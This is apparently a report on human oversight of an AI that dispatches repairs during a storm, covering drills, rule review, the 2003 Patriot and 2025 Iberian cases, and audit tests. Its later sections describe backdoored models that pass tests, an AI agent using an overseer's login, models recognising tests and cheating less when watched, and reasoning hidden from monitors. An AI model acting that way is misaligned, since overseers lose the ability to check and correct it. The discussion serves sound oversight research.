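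The storm company can get most of its independent information by telephone. The commander's assistant could call three sites an hour, chosen at random, and compare the answers with the AI's map. If the map is wrong about 10% of sites, three calls have a 27% chance of finding at least one error, and 18 calls over six hours have an 85% chance. The assistant should ask people what they can see from where they are, because a crew leader who reads the answer off a tablet is only repeating the AI's map. When an answer differs from the map, the company should treat that site as unknown until someone has checked it in person.

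Each summary should also state where every important claim came from, how old it is and whether an AI interpreted it. Before making an irreversible decision, the commander should look at one piece of the original evidence, such as a photograph or meter reading. On the Chinese ship, that would have meant opening the cargo records before the aircraft took off.

### A training programme

The company can practise all of this before the storm season. A reasonable yearly programme, with illustrative frequencies, would have four parts.

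| Exercise | Who takes part | How often | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated storm with injected failures | Duty officers, commander and deputies | Every two months | How many failures they notice at storm speed, and how soon |
| Changing the limits | Commander, deputies and safety officer | In the same simulations | Minutes from the news to a working new rule |
| Manual operation | Duty officers and crew leaders | One shift a month, in calm weather | Jobs finished, and mistakes made, without the AI |
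| Full exercise | All of these, plus the board, the regulator and the minister's office | Once a year, before the season | Whether each person makes the decisions that are theirs to make |

The injected failures should include some that are hard to notice, such as a map that looks current but is an hour old, or a wrong proposal presented with high confidence. Some sessions should contain no failure at all. Otherwise, officers learn to expect a failure in every simulation and search for it harder than they will on an ordinary shift.

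There is decent evidence that experiencing failures in training helps. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Casner and colleagues found in 2013 that airline pilots dealt well with emergencies presented the way they had practised them, but responded very unevenly when the same emergencies were unexpected. In a 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, 20 pilots practised the same skills, half in a predictable order and half in varied, unpredictable scenarios. Those trained on the varied scenarios coped better when a new problem surprised them. A storm company that repeats the same scripted exercise every year is therefore mostly preparing its staff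 for the events in that script.

Training can also prepare people for stress by teaching them how they are likely to react and what to do about it, then having them practise under growing pressure. A 1996 review led by Teri Saunders combined 37 studies and found that such training reduced anxiety and improved performance.

Simulations can be most specific to human-in-command oversight when they let people practice changing the AI's limits. The instructor might simulate a hospital moving its patients to a school, and time how long the team takes to get the AI using a corrected life-support list. If the first attempt takes half an hour, the team can find out which step took most of that time. Another session should put pressure on the commander to relax a limit that ought to stay. For example, an impatient executive might phone at 3 a.m. and ask for crew positions to count as current for 30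 minutes instead of five. The right answer is to refuse, which is easier with practice. Direct evidence for this kind of training is thin, because the pilot studies tested how people respond to failures, not how they change a machine's rules.

During manual shifts, the work goes more slowly and tired people will make mistakes that the AI wouldn't. The shifts are still worth running because one day there may be no alternative. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the power within hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. They could do this because they still knew how to run the network manually. To keep this ability, the storm company can run one district by hand for a shift, leave the AI on elsewhere, and let the officers compare their plan with the AI's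 afterwards.

The annual exercise needs to include the people with political authority, who would otherwise face these decisions for the first time during a disaster. The instructor might have a minister demand that a particular town be given priority, or present a choice that the board's policy doesn't cover. North American electricity companies take part in a similar exercise every two years called GridEx, which includes a separate session for company executives and senior government officials.

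Attending exercises achieves little unless the problems they reveal are fixed, though. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials spent several days on an exercise in which a simulated hurricane, "Pam", flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The exercise had helped Louisiana improve its plan for evacuating people by car. But officials had not finished planning for people without cars, partly because follow-up workshops had been delayed for lack of money, and tens of thousands were stranded. After each exercise, the storm company should make a short list of things to fix, give each a named person and a deadline, and provide enough money to finish them before the season starts.

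## Running a crisis and its recovery as conditions change

A storm can soon make the rules written before it out of date, so the commander has to keep checking them against events and replacing them. Incident commanders already work this way. The *National Incident Management System (NIMS) Planning P*, from the US federal disaster agency FEMA, describes a repeating cycle in which the commander updates the objectives, staff choose tactics and prepare a plan, and the crews get a briefing. A new operational period then begins, and everyone assesses progress before the next round of meetings. FEMA expects a new written plan for each period.

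The electricity company can run a similar loop for its AI.

1. *Activate.* The commander declares the emergency in writing, which starts the 72-hour limit on emergency authority. The board should set the trigger beforehand, for example 20,000 customers without power, so that nobody has to argue about it at midnight.
2. *Confirm the rules in force.* The AI's instructions, the gateway and the officers' screens should all show the same version number. An officer then sends the gateway a dummy command that the rules forbid, and checks that the gateway refuses it.
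3. *Review at fixed times.* The commander compares the rules with the latest escalations, blocked commands and reports from crews.
4. *Reissue, change or withdraw.* The commander signs the rules again even if nothing has changed. Otherwise they expire.
5. *Record why.* One sentence is enough. If the log says "river road closed to crews because the bridge is under water", the next commander can work out when to reopen it.

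### How long a period should last

The storm rules expire after 24 hours, but the commander should review them more often while the storm is still moving. Reviewing them too rarely leaves outdated rules in force, though each review takes people away from other work.

Let *C* be the cost of a review, *r* the number of events per hour that make a rule wrong, and *s* the hourly cost of leaving each wrong rule in place. If reviews come every *T* hours, a wrong rule stays in force for *T*/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is *C*/*T* + *r* × *s* × *T*/2, which is lowest when

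*T* = √(2*C* / (*r* × *s*)).

Suppose a review costs €4,000, mostly because the queue grows while people are in the meeting. On the first night, an event makes a rule wrong twice an hour, and each wrong rule costs €1,000 an hour. The best interval between reviews is √(8,000 / 2,000), or two hours. By the third day, this happens only once every ten hours, and the best interval is about nine hours.

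Nobody will know these figures precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors on the interval. If the commander's guess at *r* is four times too high, the reviews come only twice as often as they should. The company can therefore round the interval to fit its shifts, with a review at every handover so that the incoming commander signs rules he or she has read. The interval also has to be much longer than the time needed to write and distribute new rules. If that takes half an hour, hourly reviews would take up half the night.

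### Signs that the rules no longer fit

Some news can't wait for the next review. Four signs should prompt the commander to act immediately.

| Sign | What to do at once | What to do when someone has found the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations cluster on one new kind of case | Require approval for every action of that kind | Write a rule for it, then end the approvals |
| The AI constantly hits the same limit | Keep the limit and look at the blocked commands | Relax the limit if they were safe; stop that type of work if they were dangerous |
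| Several forecasts fail together | Tighten every limit that relies on a forecast | Relax the limits once forecasts match measurements again |
| Crews' reports contradict the AI's picture | Stop switching in that area, or everywhere if the reports come from all over | Restart with approval for each action |

People can easily see a cluster where there is none, so whoever looks for patterns across cases needs a threshold for judging them. Suppose the officers receive 60 escalations an hour, and three of them usually concern flooded equipment. Nine or more would arrive by chance in only about one hour in 260. Someone who watches 20 types of case this way will get a false alarm roughly every 13 hours, which is tolerable. When the alarm is real, officers should require their approval for every action of that type, because the AI escalates only the cases it finds doubtful and may be making the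 same mistake in cases where it is confident.

People are tempted to relax a limit that the AI keeps hitting. For example, the gateway might refuse 30 switching commands an hour because each would move more than 5 MW. If homes are drawing twice their normal power after a long outage, the limit is working as intended, and the AI should reconnect customers in smaller groups. But if the gateway is grounding drones because the storm damaged lines outside the mapped area, the map is too small, and the commander can enlarge it with the safety officer's signature.

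If the forecasts of wind, demand and repair times all miss badly at once, the errors probably share a cause, such as a bad weather feed, which may also affect other rules. The commander should rely on measured values until someone finds the cause.

All four signs appear only after the rules have begun to fail. In 2003 and 2025, that left people with a minute or less.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

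Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly, and can launch missiles at them automatically or on an operator's command. Montgomery (2019) describes it in *Trust in the Machine* as narrow AI with a human on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the inquiry findings published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2004, the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the Patriot crew. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence,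 as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

The inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were far too broad, because programmers had based them on weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they had a poor picture of the airspace around them. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

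The next night, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre reconstructs the incident in *Army of None* (2018). Crews had kept their launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado so that they couldn't fire. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched at once.

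In effect, the army had tightened a limit after the first accident without checking which mode the system would be in once someone lifted that limit. The second step of the working cycle, confirming the rules in force, is meant to catch this. The storm company should test what its AI will do when a limit ends as well as when it begins. If the gateway has blocked 40 switching commands during a pause, it should delete them, or all 40 may go through when the pause ends.

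The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose every flight passed within a battery's range and the software misclassified only one in 10,000 as a missile. Operators would have seen about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on their screens would have been friendly aircraft. A classifier needs a very low error rate when almost everything it classifies is harmless. The storm company's AI has the same problem if it searches thousands of healthy lines for a few dangerous ones.

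The panel wanted operators to be more involved, but Montgomery, a US Navy officer, worries about relying too much on human involvement. *Trust in the Machine* opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer. The ship's defences could have acted on their own, but the captain had set them to wait for permission. The crew had less than five seconds to respond, and the ship was lost. Montgomery argues that policymakers have assumed there will be time for human judgement and that it will be better than the machine's.

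The Tornado case only partly supports either side. A person made the decision and had time to make it, but saw little beyond the software's mistaken label. Another approval step would not have helped without a better source of information. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles would have helped more, though they would have somewhat increased the danger to the battery's crew from an unusual missile. The battery's rules should also have become stricter while it was cut off from the wider network.

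### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in under half a minute. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up an investigation led by experts from unaffected countries. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. The table combines the report's account of the collapse with preliminary restoration times from ENTSO-E (2025).

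| Local time | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Operators damp two spells of oscillation, which raises the voltage | People following a protocol |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 1,650 MW or so disconnects across south-western Spain and beyond | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:21 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe; customers lose power in stages; lines to France and Morocco disconnect | Automatic protection |
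| 12:33:24 | Total collapse | |
| 12:44 | First line from France back in service | People |
| 13:04 | Link with Morocco back in service | People |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese power stations restart after failed attempts | People |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid restored | People |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid restored | People |

The operators' response to the oscillations contributed to the collapse. They followed a protocol agreed between Spain and France, which included switching in more lines and reducing exports. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that switching in 11 lines damped the oscillations but worsened the overvoltage. The voltage was still within its permitted range afterwards, so the operators got no warning from the limits that their actions were bringing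 the grid closer to a dangerously high voltage.

The tools for lowering the voltage were too slow. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that pull the voltage down, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. They could reconnect them only by hand, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, the Spanish government's analysis, adds that operators called for another power station to help control the voltage. Operators confirmed the order at about 12:26, seven minutes before the collapse, but the fastest station available needed an hour and a half.

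Once generators began to disconnect, each loss raised the voltage further and set off more disconnections. Many protective devices had settings that didn't meet requirements or suit the grid's needs. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) puts the transmission-side voltage in Granada at 417.9 kV when the first transformer disconnected, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV.

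The last defence was load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers that helped Great Britain in 2019. It activated as designed, but it was built for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded, and La Moncloa thinks this probably made the overvoltage worse. Red Eléctrica (2025), an interested party as Spain's grid operator, also maintains that the defences worked as planned but couldn't contain an incident of this kind.

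Recovery took more than 15 hours and depended on people. Spain first drew on power from France and Morocco, while Portugal began with power stations that can start without the grid (a black start). By 15:30 Spain had eight separate islands of restored network, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Operators gradually joined them, though some lines disconnected repeatedly.

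Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, called the recovery "swift and effective". But it found that nobody had ever fully tested the process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some of the power stations in the restart plan weren't available when the operator needed them, so it had to use others. The CNMC wants the operator to make sure planned maintenance never takes too many of these stations out of service at once. The storm company has a similar weakness if its printed lists assign work to crews who are on holiday.

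### What carries over to modern AI

Neither system was modern AI. Patriot's software followed classification rules written by engineers, and the Iberian protections were mostly devices that compared one measurement with one setting. Neither could interpret a weather report, consult a colleague or explain why its output might be wrong. A current AI model might have flagged doubt about whether a missile would fly like a Tornado, or detected that voltage was climbing after each intervention. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how good a modern AI's judgement would be in a crisis.

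They are much better evidence about the limits around the AI, because the storm company enforces those with simple devices of the same kind. Its gateway will also block a correct command, or let through one that is harmful in conditions nobody expected. The company should check each automatic limit against an emergency that calls for the opposite action. For instance, a limit on how fast the AI can disconnect customers protects them on an ordinary night but could be disastrous when the company has to shed load quickly.

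The Iberian case also shows how the company can judge whether a power to intervene is real, by comparing how long the intervention takes with the time available. A reserve that takes 90 minutes to start cannot stop a collapse that takes 27 seconds, so it has to be running beforehand, or something automatic has to take its place. During the 15 hours of recovery, by contrast, people had time to try a restart, see it fail and try again.

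### When contact is lost

A power cut soon disables the communications people need to restore power. Spain plans to require mobile operators to keep their networks running for up to four hours in a blackout, according to CircleID's *Spain to Require Four Hours of Mobile Service During Power Blackouts*. Large repairs often take longer. Once a phone mast's batteries run out, the five-minute rule on crew positions blocks every line where nearby crews might be working. The company should therefore give crew leaders radios or satellite phones, and treat phone masts as urgent repairs.

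Pilots who lose radio contact follow published rules about where to fly next, so controllers can predict what they will do and keep other aircraft away. The storm company's arrangements should be just as predictable. A crew leader who can't reach anyone could finish the current job, leave the padlock on, and drive to an agreed meeting point at the next even hour. If the AI loses contact with the commander and the duty officers, it could keep dispatching under the existing rules for an hour, without starting any new switching, and then return to its normal limits.

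The most dangerous moment may come when contact returns. People may have operated switches by hand while contact was lost, so the AI's map can be wrong even if it looks up to date. Before the AI sends its first command to an area, someone should check the map against the actual position of every switch there.

### Deliberate interference

An attacker can produce any of the four signs. Fake crew reports could persuade the commander to stop a system that is working well, and false fuel readings could send the repair crews to the wrong hospital. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that attackers can poison an AI's data or plant a backdoor, so that the AI behaves normally until a hidden trigger sets it off.

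During a storm, an attack may look like bad luck. The commander doesn't need to know which it is before acting, because contradictory information is a reason to stop switching in either case. Recovery, however, depends on the cause. After an honest error, the company can correct the map and restart. After a suspected attack, it should cut the AI's remote connections, confirm orders by calling people back on numbers it already holds, and run the network by hand. Ordinary tests can't show that the AI is safe again, since a model with a backdoor is designed to pass them. The company needs a clean copy from before the intrusion, and if it can't tell when the intrusion began, it should do without the AI until the storm is over.

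### The order of restoration

Power reaches homes through main lines, then substations, then local lines, so repairing a street's lines reconnects nobody until its substation is live. The storm company's AI has to work roughly from the centre outwards, while keeping every site on the life-support list above four hours of backup power. Its next priority is the services that other repairs rely on, such as phone masts, water pumps and fuel depots. Enlit reported that Portugal's grid operator made a similar choice in 2025, when it gave priority to hospitals, water supply and transport.

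Restoring power too quickly can cause new outages. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) explains that each group of customers the operators reconnect lowers the grid's frequency. If it falls too far, automatic protection cuts people off again. Operators therefore often limit the load they reconnect at once to 5% of the running generation capacity.

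This matters if the storm company has to run a district as an island, cut off from the national grid. With 100 MW of local generation, each step can add at most 5 MW. To allow for demand doubling after a long outage, the AI should choose groups of customers that normally use 2.5 MW. The steps can be larger in parts of the network still connected to the national grid.

### Fairness between districts

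The storm rules reserve five crews for the customers who have waited longest, because ranking repairs by customers reconnected per crew-hour favours towns. By the third day, five crews may be too few. Suppose that on Wednesday evening, 4,000 of the city's 120,000 customers have no power, mostly because of new faults that morning. In the hills, 6,000 of 8,000 customers have had no power since Monday. City repairs reconnect 40 customers per crew-hour, compared with ten in the hills.

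Ten crews working for ten hours could reconnect all 4,000 city customers, or 1,000 in the hills. But another night without heating does more harm to people who have already gone two nights without it. The commander could raise the number of crews reserved for the hills from five to 15, which would delay reconnection in the city by some hours. The commander should publish this decision, along with each district's share of customers still without power and its longest wait.

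The AI can also neglect a district because it receives few reports from there. People in a valley with no phone signal send few fault reports and no complaints, so an AI that estimates damage from reports may give the valley low priority. The commander should treat a lack of reports as missing information and send someone to look.

### Making a line live again

Re-energising lines becomes more dangerous as the recovery goes on. Crews are tired, some come from other companies and don't know the network, and their phones may not appear on the AI's map. A household generator can also feed power backwards into a line the company has switched off. The local transformer raises the voltage to thousands of volts, so the line can be deadly even when every switch is open. Crews protect themselves by testing the line and connecting it to earth before they touch it.

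To make the line live, the company should require these steps in order.

1. The crew leader counts the crew, confirms that everyone is clear, and has them remove the earth connections.
2. Each worker removes his or her own padlock.
3. The crew leader phones the duty officer, who checks the padlocks and the crews against the list for the whole line, including borrowed crews.
4. The officer approves the AI's proposal to switch.
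5. The gateway checks the crews' positions again and sends the command.
6. The crew confirms from a safe distance that the line is working.

The AI can prepare the list and propose the switching, but it should never infer that a line is clear because a job's planned time is over or a crew's van has driven away, since one worker may have stayed behind.

### From speed to review

The case for human-in-command oversight weakens as the AI proposes fewer actions. At the height of the storm, it proposed 1,000 an hour and the three officers could check 180. If it proposes 150 an hour by Wednesday, they will have time to approve each one.

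The escalation formula leads to the same conclusion. In the early evening of the storm, asking an officer about a transformer cost €2,000, and the AI had to ask if its chance of error was above 0.5%. With no queue and few customers waiting, asking might cost €200, which lowers the threshold to 0.05%. The company can't show that the AI's error rate is that low, so every such decision should now go to a person.

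Having officers approve every van journey, even when they have time, would teach them to click without reading. It is better to move the costly and irreversible decisions to human-in-the-loop oversight, give each one several minutes, and check a sample of the rest. The commander can make the change district by district, starting where repairs are nearly finished. If a second storm arrives on Wednesday night, the commander can restore the AI's wider permissions but has to sign for them again.

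### Handing emergency authority back

The commander declared the emergency at 18:00 on Monday, so the emergency authority ends at 18:00 on Thursday unless the board renews it. The board should renew it only if the company's normal staff and rules can't handle the remaining work. If the board kept renewing it until every customer had power, the whole network could stay under emergency rules for weeks because of a few remote farms. If only the hills still need emergency rules, the board can renew the authority for the hills alone.

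After the April 2025 blackout, Spain's grid operator suspended the electricity market and chose by itself which power stations should run. According to Red Eléctrica, 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00 on 29 April. The CNMC records that the operator kept control of scheduling until 23:59 that day and that normal arrangements returned on the 30th. This 17-hour delay is a reasonable model, because a network that has just restarted can fail again and a fixed end time lets everyone prepare for the handover.

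At the storm company, handing back emergency powers requires checks as well as a signature. The safety officer should go through the log and confirm that every relaxed limit has ended, every temporary account is closed and every borrowed crew is off the dispatch list. The gateway can compare its current settings with a copy saved before the storm and list the differences. An officer then sends a dummy command, as on Monday, but this time one that only the emergency rules allowed, and checks that the gateway refuses it.

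Staff will want to keep some emergency permissions because they worked well. They may be right, but a risk that was justified when 200,000 customers had no power may not be justified on a normal day. These permissions should end with the others on Thursday. The commander can propose that the board add them to the normal rules, and people will have weeks to examine the proposal.

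## Testing whether the humans are in command

After the storm, the company will hold signed rules, an approval for every switching operation and a complete log, but it could hold all of these even if the commander signed whatever arrived and the officers approved operations without reading them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for real control that an auditor can turn into tests. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons, and "tracing" means that the behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could influence it.

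### Five tests

The auditor should report to the board, not to the commander or the supplier. The tests use the real control room and gateway but dummy switches, so a failure harms nobody. The figures are illustrative.

| Test | Example of a pass | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a goal or limit | The commander replaces a hospital with a school on the life-support list, and the AI redirects crews to the school | The AI follows people's current wishes | Faults in rules the auditor didn't change |
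| Create a case just past a threshold | With 69% of sensors reporting, the AI hands over all switching | The threshold works at its stated value | Dangers for which nobody set a threshold |
| Order a halt and time it | Every drone has landed and every switching sequence has ended within six minutes | People can stop the equipment as well as the software | Whether anyone would order a halt in a real emergency |
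| Ask a duty officer to name the rules in force | The officer's answers match the gateway's settings | The people on shift know what they are overseeing | Whether they would enforce the rules under pressure |
| Trace one past decision | Within an hour, the auditor finds the person who authorised the limits, who can explain them | Somebody answers for the limits | Whether the limits were sensible |

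An AI's choices vary a little from run to run, so one changed decision is weak evidence that new rules had an effect. The auditor can measure this variation by replaying 50 saved situations twice under the old rules, and then replay them once under the new ones. If the change should affect 12 situations, decisions in the other 38 should vary no more than they did between the two runs under the old rules. The auditor should look at the orders that crews receive, because agents in the experiments on broken constraints often wrote a rule down and then broke it.

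Each threshold case needs a matching case on the other side of the threshold, such as 71% of sensors. Otherwise, an AI that escalated everything would pass. Another case should omit the reading, and the gateway should treat the missing reading as a crossed threshold.

Testers should time the halt from the moment the officer gets a reason to stop the AI. Suppose the officer takes 90 seconds to decide and 20 to find the control, and the AI stops issuing commands 35 seconds later, after sending about 40 more. The last switching sequence ends three minutes after that. The officer accounts for 110 of the 145 seconds before the commands stop, so practice would help more than faster software. The officer should then try to restart the AI without a second person, and the gateway should block the attempt because a restart requires two signatures.

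Giving officers a situation is a better test than asking them to recite the rules. For example, if a crew's last position is seven minutes old and the AI proposes energising the line, the officer should refuse. Officers may look up a figure if they can find it in seconds. The auditor should question them separately, since different answers may mean that a rule change reached only some of them.

The auditor should pick the action to trace at random from the gateway's log, because the company may have a well-documented one ready. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, considers a doctor who overrides an AI's recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but not what the doctor saw or whether there was still time to intervene. One participant points out that nobody can reconstruct these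 facts unless they were recorded at the time. The storm company already plans to record what the officer's screen showed, and it should also record whether the action was still reversible.

### What a clean record proves

If the auditor tests a limit 300 times and the AI's true breach rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no breaches is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A test with no breaches therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a slightly lower rate, which could still mean nearly ten breaches an hour if the AI takes 1,000 actions an hour.

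After *n* trials without a breach, the upper limit on the breach rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the AI would average no more than one breach in 72 hours at storm speed, the auditor would need about 216,000 clean trials. A single breach in the 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

This calculation works only if the trials are independent. If the auditor writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times, the AI may do much the same thing every time. The 300 trials then provide little more evidence than 30 would, and 30 cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. If the supplier fixes a fault, the auditor should test the repair on new cases, because the supplier could otherwise keep adjusting the AI until it passed the old ones.

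The auditor can learn more from 300 trials by choosing hard cases. If only 100 of the 1,000 hourly actions come up against a limit and all the trials resemble those 100, the upper bound on breaches falls to one an hour.

The gateway is much easier to check because it applies fixed rules. Engineers can read its code and test every rule at its boundary, without estimating a rate from a sample. If the gateway works, it blocks any attempt by the AI to break those rules.

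### Checklists and experiments

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how to test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseers are trained. In an experiment, real overseers watch the system for a set time, and the auditor measures how many bad outputs they notice and correctly override.

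Checklists are inexpensive, but an arrangement can pass one and still not work. Experiments test whether it works, but they need specialists, and results from one control room may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments after software updates or staff changes. Some duties are hard to test by either method because there is no agreed measure of whether an output is fair, or of whether an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, organisations could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

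*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a recent example of the checklist approach, turns Article 14 into questions such as who is responsible for oversight and which anomalies overseers must hear about. The storm company could answer these questions well even if nobody had ever pressed the stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a more demanding check of whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. But an auditor might mark that check as passed after reading the training records, which are much weaker evidence than watching an officer intervene.

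Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That is sensible, but it would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear but misleading answer. For instance, the stop button may exist, but a tired officer may hesitate for ten minutes before pressing it. The storm company should instead choose the method to suit the question. It can check documents to see whether it has named deputies and written the supplier's limits into the contract, but it needs an experiment to test anything a person has to do under time pressure. This approach also fits Article 14, which, according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), requires more than a person's presence.

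The company can run a small test itself by having the auditor hide 30 wrong proposals among several hundred good ones during a simulated storm. Suppose the officers catch 24, or 80%, the same rate the commander used to set the escalation thresholds. With only 30 errors in the test, their true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The auditor should also count the good proposals that officers refused, because an officer who refused everything would catch all 30 errors.

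Knowing why officers missed the other six errors helps in choosing a remedy. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers need to receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need to be able to act, and an effective action has to be available. Three of the six errors might have involved data that never appeared on the screen. Officers might have overlooked two more, and noticed the last but believed that a manager had to agree before they could refuse. In that case, more practice at spotting errors would help only with the two they overlooked.

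### A template for documenting oversight

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template that an organisation can fill in before an audit. It has three parts.

1. *The task.* Its goals and risks, the AI and its known failures, the people who work with it, and the organisation around them.
2. *The oversight.* Its purpose, the tools, the overseers' skills and authority, and how they report problems.
3. *The process.* What the overseers monitor and how often, how they assess risk and reach decisions, and how they intervene.

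The organisation completes the second and third parts separately for real-time oversight, for systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and for compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The storm company would list its duty officers under real-time oversight and the person who looks for patterns under systemic oversight. It might have nobody to list under compliance oversight during a storm, because the regulator sees the log only afterwards.

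The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that neither of two overseers might end up responsible. These trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan. They did not measure whether it reduces harm, which is Gaube and colleagues' criterion for effective oversight.

### Protecting the overseers

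An attacker may find it easier to target the people who oversee an AI than the AI itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the overseers, their software and their managers as a single system and looks for its weak points. Attackers could steal an overseer's login, bribe or threaten the overseer, overload the network so that nobody can intervene, or alter the logs. An AI agent pursuing its own aims might also use an overseer's login. The paper's countermeasures include intrusion detection, encryption, training against manipulation, and secure ways for staff to report threats. It also recommends a "red team", an independent group that simulates attacks. The paper identifies these threats by analysis and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

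The storm company's division of powers already limits some of the damage an attacker can do. An attacker who steals a crew leader's login can stop work at one site but can't relax any limit. The auditor can test other defences with the board's permission. A red team might phone a duty officer at night, pose as a manager and ask for an approval. The auditor should also disconnect the control room during an exercise and check that the AI starts no new switching.

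The company needs a second copy of the gateway's log that neither the officers nor the AI can edit. Without it, the auditor can't rely on the trace test, because someone may have changed the record to point to the wrong person.

### Why a passed test may not predict behaviour

Tests are most useful if an AI behaves the same way in them as in a real disaster, but recent models are increasingly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test and one real case, the models' scores rated the test as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models nearly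 caught up with American ones at recognising tests within a few months.

A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily act differently in one, and the evidence on this is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small, tentative experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If the storm company's AI behaved like Fable 5.2, a test it recognised could understate its breach rate by a factor of about five.

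Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap, with all six models in their OpenAI study doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and wrong descriptions moved its results in opposite directions. This may partly explain peralice's result, because the added line also described what the benchmark measured. Because the error may go either way, an auditor can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

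More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a test in which a new model continues real past conversations, with personal details removed. The storm company can test its AI in a similar way by replaying its logs of past storms. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators usually can't get data from real use because users' conversations are private, but the storm company can give its auditor the logs. Replaying them still reveals little about how the AI would behave in a storm unlike past ones.

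OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

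*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. Overseers often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning, and they have less to read when the model can do more without writing.

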